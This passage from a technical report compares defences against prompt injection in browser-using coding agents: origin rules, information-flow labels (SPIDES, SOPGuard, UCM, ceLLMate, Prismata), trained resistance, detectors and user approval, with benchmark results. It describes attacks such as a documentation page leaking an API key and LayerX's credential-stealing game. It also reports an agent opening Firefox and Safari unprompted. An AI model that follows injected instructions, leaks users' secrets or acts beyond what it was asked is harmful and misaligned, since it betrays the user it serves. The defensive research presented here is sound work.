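- With several origins, it can make no requests, because the harness can't tell which of them influenced the model.

Under this rule, reading the guide puts the guide's origin on the list, so the harness refuses the request to `localhost:3000`. The key is safe because the agent never reaches it, but the developer can't test the checkout page without starting a new session and copying over the useful parts of the guide by hand.

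The rule is even stricter for coding agents if applied literally. Trail of Bits counts each file as a separate origin, so an agent that had loaded two source files could make no requests. It also recommends treating web search as a tool that returns several origins, and letting the agent use that tool only while the list is empty. The agent would therefore be able to run a search but not open any of the results. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term proposal that needs further research.

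The rule also permits leaks within a single site. In Trail of Bits' own attack on Instagram, the malicious message, the contact names and the chat that could leak them all belonged to the same origin.

Google's design for the Gemini agent in Chrome lets the agent work across several sites but tries to limit it to those the task needs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a user asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to a supermarket basket, the recipe site can be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. Before passing a page to the model, Chrome leaves out frames from all other origins.

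A gating function decides which origins enter the two sets. It doesn't receive web content, so a malicious page can't directly cause it to admit the attacker's site. Chrome also checks any new origin that the agent proposes to visit or that a page opens by itself. Another check, which doesn't use a model, restricts addresses written by the agent to known public ones, much as OpenAI's address index does.

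A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action after the main model chooses it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and it vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. After a veto, the main model tries a different plan, and it can return control to the user if the vetoes continue.

The critic is still a model and can make mistakes. A misled agent might also propose an action that looks reasonable from its description alone, such as submitting a form on a site the task already involves. Code enforces the origin sets, but a model helps decide what belongs in them, so Chrome's protection is only partly independent of models.

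Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, or signs in with a saved password. The agent itself is supposed to pause before making purchases or payments and before sending messages.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version of Google's design tracked only the read-writable set. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, Chrome with Gemini could still read a frame from another site, which is consistent with Parker's description. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) named the critic, the limit to relevant origins and human approval as the main protections in Chrome's auto browse feature, but did not say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

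Berschadski also says that companies can apply their data-loss rules to agents, and that an agent can reach only data its user is authorised to see. The second limit does little against the confused deputy problem, because an attacker who misleads an agent usually wants data the user is authorised to see.

### Labels that follow the text

An origin list records which origins the agent has visited, but not which origin each piece of text came from. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to track this. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text and labels it with the page's origin. When the agent enters text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

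Labelling is harder when the agent changes the text. If it reads several payments on a bank's website and calculates their average, the average may not appear on the bank's page. SOPGuard therefore prompts the agent's model to list the stored items it used, and gives the result all of their labels.

A simpler method would attach every origin in the session's history to every new piece of text. Wang and colleagues rejected it because a user who had visited a bank would get a warning about every later comment on an unrelated site. In their tests with text from up to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 chose the right labels most of the time, and the average overlap between the chosen and correct sets was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

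SOPGuard cut violations to zero on SOPBench, the benchmark described earlier that measures leaks between sites. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the researchers found no significant drop in the number completed.

The zero violation rate applies to attackers who did not adapt to the defence. The researchers also wrote attacks meant to make the model name the attacker's page as the only source of the stolen text. Handwritten versions had almost no effect, but versions refined over many attempts raised the violation rate slightly. SOPGuard compares labels in code, but a model supplies some of those labels, so an attacker can still try to mislead that model.

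### How SPIDES labels pages and checks actions

Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES so that its protection does not depend on any model's judgement. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by its source and permitted readers and blocks actions the labels don't allow. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of the idea in 1976.

The user first lists the origins whose operators they trust. SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites. Their operators then add two labels to parts of their pages:

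- The integrity label is Trusted if the operator vouches for the content, and Untrusted if it does not, as with a customer's review.
- The reader label names who may receive the content. This can be the user alone, the user and certain origins, or Public, which includes everyone.

SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as Untrusted and Public. The harness also keeps a pair of labels for the agent's context, which starts as Trusted and Public. If *I* and *R* are the integrity and reader labels of some text on a page, SPIDES hides the text when this condition holds:

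```
(I_context = Trusted and I = Untrusted)
or R_context is not a subset of R
```

It hides text that would make the context less trustworthy or reduce the number of parties who may receive it. Suppose a shop's page shows a price, a review and a saved card number that only the user and the shop may read. The agent sees the price, but placeholders such as `[var_2]` and `[var_3]` replace the review and the card number.

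The agent can use a placeholder without seeing its contents, for example by entering the card number in the shop's payment form. It can also send a placeholder to a quarantined model, which is separate and has no tools. That model's answer goes into another placeholder, which the agent can reveal, send back to the quarantined model or report to the user, but not use in a browser action.

If the agent has to see the hidden text, it can ask SPIDES to reveal it. SPIDES then updates the labels of the context:

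```
I_context becomes Untrusted if I = Untrusted
R_context becomes the intersection of R_context and R
```

After the agent reveals the card number, for instance, only the user and the shop may receive information from the context. The labels never become less strict during a session, because the harness can't verify that the model has stopped using something it read.

Before most actions, SPIDES applies one or both of these tests:

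- The trusted-action test passes if neither the context nor the action's input contains Untrusted information.
- The permitted-flow test passes if the receiving origin is among the permitted readers of the context and of every placeholder in the input.

Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site could use the user's account, so these actions must pass the trusted-action test. The same actions on other sites, and typing without submitting on any site, need to pass only one of the tests. SPIDES asks the user about actions that don't meet these requirements. It always blocks functions that run scripts, because it can't predict their effects.

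An agent that has seen no Untrusted text can send private data to any site. The rules deliberately allow this because no attacker could have influenced the agent's choice, but they don't protect the user from the agent's own mistakes.

### One job under four designs

The table shows how the main designs handle the checkout test. It assumes that the agent reveals the guide's text under SPIDES because it needs to understand the guide. The developer has put the local application, but not the guide's site, on SPIDES's trusted list and has labelled the key as readable only by the user and the application. The Chrome column shows the full design with both origin sets.

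| Step | Trail of Bits' rule | Chrome | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the guide | Passes | Passes if the site is relevant | Passes | Passes, and the context becomes Untrusted |
| Open the local application | Blocked | Depends on the address check | Passes | Needs approval |
| Type invented card details | Not reached | Passes if the application is writable | Passes | Passes |
| Click the payment button | Not reached | May need approval | Passes | Needs approval |
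| View the settings page | Not reached | Passes | Passes | Needs approval to open; the key is hidden |
| Type the key into a comment on the guide | Not reached | Blocked if the guide is read-only | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Open the attacker's address with the key in it | Blocked | Blocked | Not covered by the published check | Needs approval |

Parker does not explain how Chrome's address check treats local addresses such as `localhost:3000`, which are not public. The developer might therefore have to open the local application and share the tab with the agent.

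SOPGuard would let the test run without interruption. But Wang and colleagues describe its check as applying to functions that enter text in a page, such as `fill` and `type_at`. An agent could leak the key without those functions by opening a web address that contains it, so SOPGuard would need to check navigation as well.

SPIDES protects the key but interrupts the application test. Once the agent has revealed the guide's text, the agent's context is Untrusted and Public. Typing invented details passes the permitted-flow test because Public includes `localhost:3000`. Clicking the payment button requires a Trusted context, so the user has to approve it. If the agent tries to send the key to the attacker, both tests fail because the context is Untrusted and the attacker's site is not among the key's permitted readers.

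The developer can avoid most of these approvals by keeping the guide hidden from the agent. The agent could ask the quarantined model to summarise the guide, then pass the summary to the developer without seeing it. The agent's context would stay Trusted, so it could open the application and click the button without approval. This doesn't help if the agent itself has to understand the guide, for example to write code.

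Diagnosing a fault is harder because SPIDES lets the agent fetch the browser's console messages and network log but labels both as Untrusted and readable only by the user. If the agent reveals an error message, even the local application is no longer a permitted reader of its context. From then on, the agent needs approval to type in the form as well as to click its buttons. It also can't run a script to measure a misplaced button. An agent that repeatedly tests a page and reads the console would need frequent approvals.

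### Masking text and checking requests

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that hides reviews, comments and other content that a site's owner can't vouch for. The design assumes that the owner is honest but that the site's users may not be.

The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden content, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The answer therefore can't contain an instruction to visit an attacker's site. If the agent needs text, the user has to approve it first.

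On ten test websites, agents using UCM completed about as many tasks as unprotected agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the strengthened prompt injection attacks succeeded.

A restricted answer can still be false. A malicious comment might make the quarantined model label a non-critical issue as critical, and the agent might then act on the wrong issue. UCM also does not control where private data goes. In the checkout job, it would show the agent everything the guide's owner wrote, so it would not protect against an attack by the owner.

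*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that leave the browser instead of the text that enters the model. The request a click causes often has a fixed meaning, even though the click itself does not. On GitLab, for example, a POST request to a particular address adds a new SSH key, which gives its holder access to the account's code.

With ceLLMate, a site's owner publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions such as viewing a basket or placing an order. Before the agent starts, a model chooses the smallest set of permissions for the user's task, and the user confirms them. The model sees only the task and the available permissions, so web pages can't influence its choice. ceLLMate then blocks everything outside those permissions.

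Conditions can be specific, such as a maximum price per order. Meng and colleagues point out that a $50 limit would still allow two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

To test ceLLMate, the researchers wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Loading a series of pages took 7.25% to 15% longer with ceLLMate, depending on the size of the sitemap.

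ceLLMate does not track what influenced a permitted request. An agent allowed to comment on issues could put a secret in a comment. In the checkout job, ceLLMate would block the attacker's site if the task did not involve it. But if the attacker ran the guide's site, which the user had asked the agent to visit, a permitted request to that site could contain the key.

### What a common test found

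Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES, SOPGuard and UCM on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 invented websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They used five models and assumed a very strong attacker who controlled a model's output whenever untrusted text reached it. In most attacks, they replaced the model's next actions with ones that served the attacker. The test therefore measures how well the rules contain a compromised model, not how often attacks compromise one.

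No attack succeeded against SPIDES. The success rate was 4.6% to 6.8% against UCM and 53.2% to 73.2% against SOPGuard, depending on the model. With no defence, it was about 58% to 96%.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to stop data from moving between sites, but 26 of the 56 attacks in the test took place on a single site. Half of the 56 sought an unauthorised action instead of private data.

In one attack, a private message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile were on the same origin, so SOPGuard did not intervene, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped it from clicking the button to save the profile.

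SOPGuard can also interrupt harmless work. In one ordinary task, the agent had to look up a speaker's usual price on a second site to check a discount. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs because the product's name had moved between sites. SPIDES prompted for approval in only four runs.

UCM stopped all 50 attacks that used instructions. The other six attacks supplied false data and succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs. This follows from UCM's design, which restricts the form of an answer but not what the agent does with it.

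The zero result for SPIDES follows largely from its rules and the test's assumptions. The researchers labelled every part of the 28 sites themselves and assumed a user who approved every safe request and refused every unsafe one. The result is good evidence that SPIDES applies its rules correctly, but it does not show how SPIDES would perform on a site with missing labels or with a user who approves requests without reading them. The same team designed SPIDES and the test, although Zverev also worked on UCM.

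SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. The table gives approximate totals, calculated from the published results for two groups of tasks.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |

SPIDES lowered the first three models' scores by 5 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher with SPIDES because, without it, the provider's safety filters stopped some runs when passwords or phishing messages appeared in the model's input. SPIDES hid that material from the main model, so the filters stopped fewer runs.

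Users also spend extra time and money. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers estimated that running the models cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as without a defence.

### Labels without the site owner's help

SPIDES gives good protection only on sites whose owners label their pages correctly. Zverev and colleagues compare this labeling to adding accessibility information for screen readers, which many sites already do. But owners have to keep the labels correct as pages change, and an owner whose customers do not use SPIDES has little reason to do so.

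Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a model could add the labels. They gave it only each page's structure, without the text, so that an attacker's words could not influence the result. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab, and even one missed group could let an attack through.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a system that labels pages during the task. For each button, link or field, the system traces the path from the outermost element of the page down to that item. A model that sees only the user's task and that path then decides whether the task requires the item. A malicious review elsewhere on the page therefore can't influence the decision about a button that changes the account's password.

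Prismata also labels the page from the top down. If it reaches a section called "customer reviews", it labels the whole section as user content before a model reads any of the reviews. Nothing inside that section can later receive more trust than the section itself. This rule follows Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. Code then removes content the task does not need and disables buttons outside the task's scope.

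The method fails if untrusted text lies on the path to a button and has no warning above it. Villa and Tan looked for such cases in 5,664 pages from public websites and recorded browsing tasks. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1.2% lay on the path to something an agent could click or fill in, and only 94 pieces, about 0.1% of the total, had no warning above them. Models labelled the content for this count too, so it is an estimate.

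In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent completed 26.6% of ordinary tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. The pop-ups tried to make the agent click through to a malicious site, so these results provide little direct evidence of whether Prismata prevents the theft of private data.

Prismata is designed for honest websites with some malicious content from users or advertisers. It would not protect the checkout test from an attacker who wrote the guide. It also does not track private data, so it can't stop a leak through a function that the task requires.

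### Labelling one's own application

Developers testing their own application can label it much more easily than a stranger could, because they know which parts display customers' messages and which display keys. One component usually produces every review or message, so labeling that component covers all of them. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand.

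ceLLMate's sitemap is also easier to write for one's own application. Web frameworks generally keep a list of the requests that an application accepts, and Meng and colleagues used GitLab's list to build their sitemap.

However, forgetting a label can expose data, because SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as Trusted and Public. If the developer lists the local application but does not label the key, an agent misled by the guide can send the key to the attacker's site without approval, since Public data may go to any site. Leaving the application off the list doesn't help, because SPIDES also treats everything on unlisted sites as Public.

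A safer approach is to label the outermost element of every page so that only the user and the application itself can read the contents. SPIDES applies that label to everything inside the element unless a label on a nested element replaces it. The developer can then mark the exceptions, and a forgotten label causes an unnecessary approval request instead of a leak. Customers' messages still need an Untrusted label, even in a test copy of the database.

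SPIDES relies on the site's operator to write the labels. It was not designed for an agent that can edit the application containing them, as a coding agent can. An agent misled by the guide could delete the label on the key before opening the settings page. Nikolić and colleagues added their labels to GitLab through a proxy between the browser and the application. A developer could do the same and keep the proxy's settings where the agent can't change them.

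Outside services are still difficult to handle because the developer can't put labels in another company's sign-in or payment page. Adding the company to the trusted list makes its unlabelled content Trusted and Public. The same applies to documentation sites. Listing the guide's site would remove many of the approvals in the checkout test, but SPIDES would then also treat the hidden instructions as Trusted.

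SPIDES also checks only browser functions. As the Antigravity attacks showed, a coding agent can take a key from a project file and send it out with other tools. The developer would need to apply the same labels to those tools, or block their access to the key and the network.

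## Defences that rely on judgement: training, detectors and human approval

SPIDES and similar systems depend on labels, permissions or lists that someone has to write. Companies also use three defences that don't need these. They train models to ignore instructions in web pages, run detectors that look for such instructions, and ask users to approve risky actions. Each works only if the model, detector or user recognises the attack.

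### How well trained models resist

A company can train a model on simulated attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. AI companies publish the results in system cards, which describe their models' safety tests. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports Anthropic's tests of the model with and without two additional safeguards. The first, prompt injection probes, inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The second, auto mode, is now the default permission mode in Claude Code and combines those probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

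| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success without probes | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, then replayed | 10 in each of 110 environments | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Computer use through the screen | Program optimised on the test cases | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Coding | Program trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
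| Coding, stronger attacker | Similar program with longer, more varied training | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |

No attacks succeeded in the 110 browser environments with auto mode on. That is a very good result, but the attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode, and 110 environments are too few to rule out a low failure rate. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, auto mode's true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

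Many of the attacks that succeeded without probes were against an older model. When a classifier flags a request for cybersecurity or biology risks, another Claude model answers it instead of Fable 5.1. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 were against these fallback models, including 20 against Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack was against the fallback model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These results show that a safeguard against one danger can weaken the defence against another, but they don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks, because the classifier may have diverted the most effective ones.

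A low attack success rate in one setting also does not reliably predict a low rate in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a graphical interface. Fable 5.1, by contrast, was more vulnerable in coding. A coding agent that also uses a browser therefore needs testing in both coding and browser use.

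Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Other companies have published less. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and that Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x. Anthropic's card includes a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which replayed 1,804 attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most other companies' models, the success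 rate was between 24% and 53%. The conditions differed because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An earlier version of Claude's Chrome extension had a 1% attack success rate against an attacker that combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

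```
1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63
```

But real attempts are not independent. If a model recognises a trick once, it will probably recognise it again, so repeating the same text gains less than the formula predicts. In another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have reached 99%. Fable 5.1's browser results show the same pattern. If attempts had been independent, a 2.64% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 26 of the 110 environments, but only 10 had one.

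An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with malicious text from real websites and had other models rewrite it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The table compares their results with those expected from 64 independent attempts at the original success rate.

| Target model | Original text, one attempt | 64 independent attempts (calculated) | Up to 64 attempts with rewriting |
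|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

Rewriting the attack more than doubled the calculated rate for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than the formula predicts, apparently because on many tasks every version of the attack failed. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the three models against the original text, but it was far easier to mislead than Sonnet 5 once the attacker adapted. A company that used fixed attacks to choose between the two would have picked the one more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

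The attack program in this experiment could see how the agent had responded and which parts of the attack had not yet succeeded. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection with each attempt. But anyone can buy Claude Code and similar products, so an attacker can test attacks on their own copy and send only the version that worked. The attacker would still have to guess the victim's project, accounts and settings.

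Attackers can also show the same text to many people's agents. If 1,000 agents read an email that succeeds 1% of the time on average, the expected number of thefts is 10. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, although the actual number could then be much higher or lower.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer therefore has to consider what a successful attack could reach as well as how often attacks succeed. A 1% attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent with an invented test account, but not for one with a key to the company's production servers.

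### What detectors catch and what they block

A detector reads a page and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Perplexity, built BrowseSafe++ to measure how well detectors do this. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, one with an injection and one without, so a detector can't succeed just by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of site.

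Most earlier benchmarks used invented attacks. In BrowseSafe++, 32,187 of the injections came from live websites that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of each injection and replaced personal details in the surrounding page. They then produced every page in four formats: HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

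The researchers also trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. The table compares the text version with two general models prompted to detect attacks. Each cell gives the approximate share of attacks caught (calculated from the published results), then the share of clean pages wrongly flagged.

| Page format | BrowseSafe-Guard | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
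| HTML | 98% / 1.4% | 97% / 14.3% | 80% / 4.0% |
| Markdown | 94% / 7.4% | 97% / 15.1% | 77% / 3.8% |
| Accessibility tree | 92% / 5.8% | 96% / 13.8% | 77% / 4.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the best overall balance and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 or more for the leading general models. But it had an advantage in this test because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

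BrowseSafe-Guard performs best on HTML, but many coding agents receive a page as a snapshot of its accessibility tree, which Playwright provides. On accessibility trees, it missed about 8% of attacks, four times as many as on HTML. The format can matter even more for other models. GPT-5.4 nano caught only about 25% of attacks in screenshots, compared with about 90% in accessibility trees, where it also flagged 39% of clean pages.

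The format also affects detection of some kinds of attack more than others. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that advertised a tool, changed the agent's role or altered its preferences, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity described a nonexistent tool, so it resembles the group with the larger drop.

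A detector also has to handle more than one language on a page. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shared no language with its page, and the most common mismatch was an English injection on a non-English page. A detector might learn to treat that mismatch as a warning sign, but an attacker could remove it by translating the injection.

False alarms are a serious problem because most pages are clean. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 accessibility trees and 10 contain an attack. At the rates in the table, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 9 of the attacks but also flag about 576 clean pages, so fewer than 2 in every 100 alarms would be real.

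The collection method probably makes detection look easier than it is. The researchers collected a page only if an existing classifier or a set of text patterns had marked it as suspicious. They then had three models judge each page twice and kept it only if at least four of the six votes identified an attack. The benchmark therefore excludes any injection subtle enough to escape either step.

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked only to look for attacks. This is a good reason to run a separate detector, even one built on the agent's own model, before the agent acts on a page.

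### An attack presented as a game

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published a test in which six products failed to recognise a theft. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the attack, which LayerX called BioShocking. A malicious page drew the agent into a game that rewarded wrong answers, then presented copying text from another page as part of the game. In the demonstration, the agent went to the user's GitHub repository, copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

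The products were ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). LayerX reported the problem to all six companies between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX said it had failed. Perplexity closed the report without making a change, and the other three companies did not respond.

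LayerX used a harmless file instead of real credentials. Neither article gives a success rate, and the reports to the companies predate Claude Fable 5.1, so the test doesn't show how often current products would fail. It does show a weakness in judging an action by its context. The agents accepted copying credentials to a stranger as a move in a game, although it is plainly wrong in ordinary work. BrowseSafe++ contains few subtle attacks, since about 96% of its injections are labelled as explicit.

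### When to ask the user

LayerX recommended that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account. A user who has asked for help with a puzzle would have good reason to refuse access to GitHub. The browser would also ask before the private data entered the agent's context, when refusing still prevents the leak. How useful approval is depends heavily on how often the browser has to ask.

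Asking the user to approve every action gives them the most chances to stop an attack, but it is hardly practical for software testing. In the bug-fixing benchmark described earlier, Qwen 3.8 Max took an average of 517 browser actions per task. At five seconds per approval, the user would spend about 43 minutes approving actions for each bug. Many people would start approving requests without reading them, or turn the requests off.

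Users get fewer approval requests if the agent asks only before consequential actions, as Chrome does for purchases and messages. But an action that leaks data may not look consequential. In the Antigravity demonstration, opening a page was enough to leak data. The list of actions that require approval therefore has to include requests to new addresses and access to private accounts, as well as payments and deletions.

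Letting the agent decide when to ask for approval interrupts the user least, but it fails once an attack has misled the agent, as happened under Antigravity's recommended settings. Auto mode in Claude Code gives this decision to a separate classifier. An attacker then has to get a malicious instruction past the probes and a harmful action past the classifier, though one well-disguised attack might do both.

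There is much less evidence about users than about models. Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who made every decision correctly, so their results put an upper limit on what approval can achieve. Complaints from Antigravity users about frequent questions, and requests that Chrome remember an earlier approval, show that some people want fewer interruptions, but not how many approve requests without reading them.

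Approval also requires the user to be present. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Claude Code to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar and then leaving the computer. A few minutes later, the agent opened a window in his regular Firefox browser, and then one in Safari, to examine the fault. Willison had not told it to use a browser. Nothing went wrong. But because the agent opened Safari with a terminal command, a rule requiring approval only for browser tool calls would not have applied.

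The harness should write the approval question itself, using the actual address, the account and the data that the agent is about to send. A user can't make a good decision from a description written by a misled agent, such as the "visual debug token" in Odson and Morris's attack.

### Why software tests are hard to judge

A normal test includes many actions that would be alarming on a real website. To check an online shop, an agent might place 20 orders, enter a false address, reset a password and delete an account. These actions are harmless if the shop is a local copy and the customers are invented. A classifier that judges only the action would block much of the test, and a user who had to approve each order would soon start approving everything.

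A user or classifier may also make the reverse mistake and approve a real order. If the local shop redirects the agent to the live one halfway through the test, the next order looks the same as the 20 already approved.

Detectors can also misclassify test pages. A developer might fill a product page with hostile reviews to check that the shop displays them safely. Build tools print errors that include a command for the developer to run, and Odson and Morris used a fake error of this kind in their attack. Real and fake errors both contain instructions, so the detector has to judge where they came from and what the command would do.

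A false alarm on a test page can recur because the agent loads the same page after every change. A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of screens would flag about three in a 50-screen application. If it blocks flagged pages, the agent would be unable to test those screens. The developer could approve a version of a screen and have the detector check it again only if its text changed.

More information about the test would make both approvals and automatic checks more useful. The harness can check whether the browser is at a local address, whether the account is on a list of test accounts, and whether a payment would go to the payment company's test service. It could let the agent place orders freely while all three conditions hold, and require the developer's approval if any of them changed. If the agent placed 20 test orders and then tried to place one on the live site, the developer would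 have to review only the last one.

A local address alone does not justify turning the checks off. The harness must also account for where the data in the test came from and which outside services the server can contact.

### What judgement can add to fixed rules

Training and detectors work even on websites whose owners have never heard of SPIDES or published a list of permitted requests. This helps coding agents considerably, because they often read documentation from many small projects.

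Defences that rely on judgement can also catch misuse within a permitted site. The social-network attack described earlier exposed the user's recovery email address without moving it to another site. A detector might have flagged the instruction in the private message, and a reviewer might have noticed that changing the profile had nothing to do with the task. Either might also catch an agent that puts a secret in a GitHub comment when it has permission to write comments.

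These defences probably work best against attackers who don't adapt. The original injections that Chen and colleagues collected from live websites succeeded in only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven models, even without a separate detector. Probes also helped against attackers trained on the test scenarios, cutting the success rate by more than three quarters in both of Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1. But an attacker needs only one success to steal a key, and with 200 attempts the stronger attack program still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

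## What a threat model should cover

A threat model sets out what a team wants to protect, who might attack it, how they could do it, and which controls apply. Teams that give coding agents a browser need one because each available control covers only part of the system. Network limits still let the agent reach permitted sites, SPIDES checks only browser functions, and models trained to resist malicious instructions still follow some of them.

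A product team can build its threat model in six steps:

1. Draw the zones that hold data, and note who can write in each.
2. List the people and programs that could cause a leak.
3. List everything that moves data between zones, including features that nobody thinks of as tools.
4. Choose a control for each route from a secret to an outsider.
5. Assume that each control fails, and write down what the outsider would get.
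6. Test each control with a fake secret.

### Zones and the flows between them

The threat model's diagram can start from the four trust zones that Trail of Bits uses for agentic browsers: the chat context, the servers that run the model, the websites, and the wider internet. Trail of Bits also sorts unsafe data transfers between these zones into four classes.

| Class | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
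| Injection | An outsider's text enters the chat context | The agent reads a page with hidden instructions |
| Context in | Private data enters the chat context | The agent opens the user's inbox |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes a site or the browser's state | The agent logs the browser in to an account |
| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The agent opens an address that contains the user's name |

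Injection alone can make an agent give false answers. Trail of Bits used a GitHub gist and a PDF to get an agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. An injection combined with reverse context in can fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites. An injection combined with context out can leak the conversation, and if the agent can also bring in private data from the user's accounts, the attacker can steal that too.

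A single tool can belong to several classes. In one attack, Trail of Bits had an agent search Google for nearby restaurants, work out the user's city from the personalised results and open a URL containing the city's name. A team might list web search as a source of untrusted text and forget that its results can also contain private data.

A threat model should also cover the browser's version. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers use outdated versions of Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, and can lack security fixes released weeks or even months earlier. An injected instruction could send such a browser to a page that exploits a known flaw, and the attacker would then no longer need the agent.

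### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent needs at least four more entries in the drawing.

| Zone | What a thief might want | Who can put text there | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Source code and keys | Colleagues, outside contributors and authors of installed packages | A commit to a public repository |
| Terminal | Any file the developer's account can open | Any program whose output the agent reads | Any program that makes network requests |
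| Local services | Databases and administration pages | Other programs, and sometimes web pages | A service that forwards data |
| Application under test | Test data, or copies of customers' data | Anyone whose messages are in its database, and the agent itself | Emails, error reports and payment requests |

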